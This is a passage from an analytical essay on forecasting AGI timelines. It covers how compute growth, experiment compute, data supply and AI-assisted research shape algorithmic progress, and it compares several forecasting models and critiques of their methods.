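dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to running more of them and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a constant rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Compute then counts twice, once in the training run and once in the experiments behind the algorithms. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

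OpenAI's own spending projections have compute growth slowing after about 2028. Applying the decomposition to these projections gives a forecast of 2033, instead of 2029, for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction, that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when algorithms stay the same. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families fit this fairly well, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. But other theories predict the same line. The model also assumes that compute limits research and that extra researchers, human or AI, would not help, so it excludes the scenario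 in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips.

Scale-dependent improvements, like the switch from LSTMs to transformers, also connect compute and algorithms. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That agrees with the group's earlier calculation from the MIT experiments, where, on a logarithmic scale, the 155-fold gain at fixed compute is half of the 21,400-fold gain with growing compute.

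The next table compares the assumptions for a gap of six orders of magnitude, roughly how much of Cotra's gap would remain at the end of 2025 at the observed growth rates. The starting growth rates are 3.0 times a year for algorithms and 3.6 times a year for physical compute. Halving the growth of compute on a logarithmic scale reduces it to 1.9 times a year.

| How algorithms depend on compute | Growth continues | Growth halves | Growth stops |
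|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| Half of the gains need larger training runs | 6 years | 9 years | 25 years |
| Gains proportional to compute growth | 6 years | 12 years | no realistic date |

The first column is the same in every row, so past trends can't show which assumption is right. The last column ranges from 13 years to no date. In the bottom row, algorithms would still improve after compute stopped growing, but more and more slowly.

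An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of scale dependence, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until training compute increases.

The same appendix offers a good counterargument. Researchers may have found so many methods that help most at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. In a lasting shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that make small runs efficient, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The halved rate would then overstate the damage. The MIT experiments can't settle this, since they tested only algorithms invented while compute was growing.

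Researchers disagree about whether compute growth will slow soon. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue to 2030. It says that among the most credible reasons they might not are changes in how society coordinates AI development, including changes in investor sentiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists power, capital and economic growth as possible limits. It also cites The Economist's count of at least 20 American data center projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

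### If better data drives the gains

If most measured algorithmic progress is really progress in data, the supply of better data is a third limit on forecast progress, besides compute and ideas. In the experiments that combined old and new recipes with old and new text, data accounted for 72% of the joint gain. If that share held for the whole 3.0-fold yearly gain and the supply of better data then ran out, the yearly gain would fall to 3.0^0.28, or 1.36-fold, which is close to the 1.3 Cotra assumed. Closing a gap of six orders of magnitude would then take nearly nine years instead of six, even with compute growing at its full rate. The 72% comes from small models and easy tests, so it may not apply to the largest training runs.

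How soon data runs out depends on its type. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes filtering web text as a likely one-time gain, while developers may be able to keep expanding the data used in later training, partly by automating its production.

Forethought argues that data will slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. Until now, developers have improved data by drawing on existing human skill, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI exceeds human experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which will take compute. AI will also be less skilled with its new inventions than with today's methods, which it learned from a huge number of human-written texts.

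Both handicaps should slow each later step by about the same proportion. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data more than doubled the length of this phase. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured whether the handicap stays constant. The argument also covers only the period after AI matches human researchers. Forethought considers serious data bottlenecks plausible before then, which is the period most AGI forecasts cover.

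### Comparing recent models

The AI Futures Project no longer derives R from the brain. Its model extends METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate all of an AI company's coding, and allows for slowing growth in compute and labor. In most of its simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI. The model treats data as improving in proportion to algorithms, so it has no separate data limit. One of the forecasters moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model.

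| Model | What drives algorithmic progress | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *Bio Anchors* (2020) | Time alone, at a fixed rate | AGI around 2050 |
| Davidson (2023) | Research effort, including work by AI | AGI in 2040; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
| GATE, from Epoch AI | Much the same as Davidson | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Research labor, judgment and compute for experiments | Automated coding around late 2030 |
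| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute for experiments | Month-long tasks in 2033, or 2029 without a slowdown |

The models forecast different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. In the models from 2023 onward, algorithmic progress depends on its inputs, whereas in Cotra's it continues at the same rate whatever happens to compute. None of the models in the table includes better data as a separate input that could run out.

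*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives no date. It asks whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Its condition is

(ln a / ln r) × e × 6.5 > 1,

where a is the yearly gain from algorithms, r is the yearly growth factor of research effort, and e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. The 6.5 measures how strongly capability responds to effective compute. The paper sets both a and r to 3, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. From a survey of Anthropic's staff, it estimates an actual increase of about 9%, which it considers generous.

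That conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and on how much of that progress would remain without larger training runs. Repeating the calculation with Ho's best guess of 10 and with Forethought's suggestion of one half gives these thresholds.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | All of it survives at fixed compute | Half of it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 31% |
| 10× | 7% | 15% |

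With a rate of 10 and no scale dependence, the estimated 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If half of the gain needs larger runs, the threshold returns to 15%. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho describes the same two corrections, which have opposite effects, and considers an explosive acceleration less likely than before, though still possible. These thresholds assume that research effort triples each year. If effort is now growing faster, as OpenAI's rising use of AI for its own coding suggests, the thresholds are too low.

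### Objections to the method

Some critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, reject the whole approach. Yudkowsky distrusted the comparisons with biology and expected a change of method that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. As Astral Codex Ten retells the argument, he added that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, so AGI should arrive before Cotra's date whether it comes from existing methods or new ones.

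Alexander thinks the expected change of method had not happened by early 2026, since scaling laws had mostly held, but he accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. Another critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, had correctly warned that an elaborate model may depend on one or two guesses, such as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

A 2026 reply to Alexander argues that the change did happen. Developers began letting trained models compute for longer before answering, which produced large gains without the usual increase in training compute. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter objected that the gain is limited because longer answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Even so, the example shows that a forecaster can describe almost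 any surprise afterward as faster algorithmic progress, so the corrected model's good fit is only modest evidence that the method works.

The reply also questions combining many rough guesses. Multiplying five independent guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically gives a result off by a factor of about five, because the errors partly cancel. But this works only if each guess is roughly right, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if none of them has anything to do with how AI develops. Growth rates are especially risky because their errors compound. Assuming that effective compute grows by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3.0 underestimates it by a factor of 150 after six years.

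The ImageNet contest shows how a trend can mislead when methods change. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Extending that trend would have predicted 16.4% in 2015 or 2016. Neural networks reached 16.4% in 2012, so the forecast was too pessimistic about the field. It was also too optimistic about the older methods, which stopped improving after 2011.
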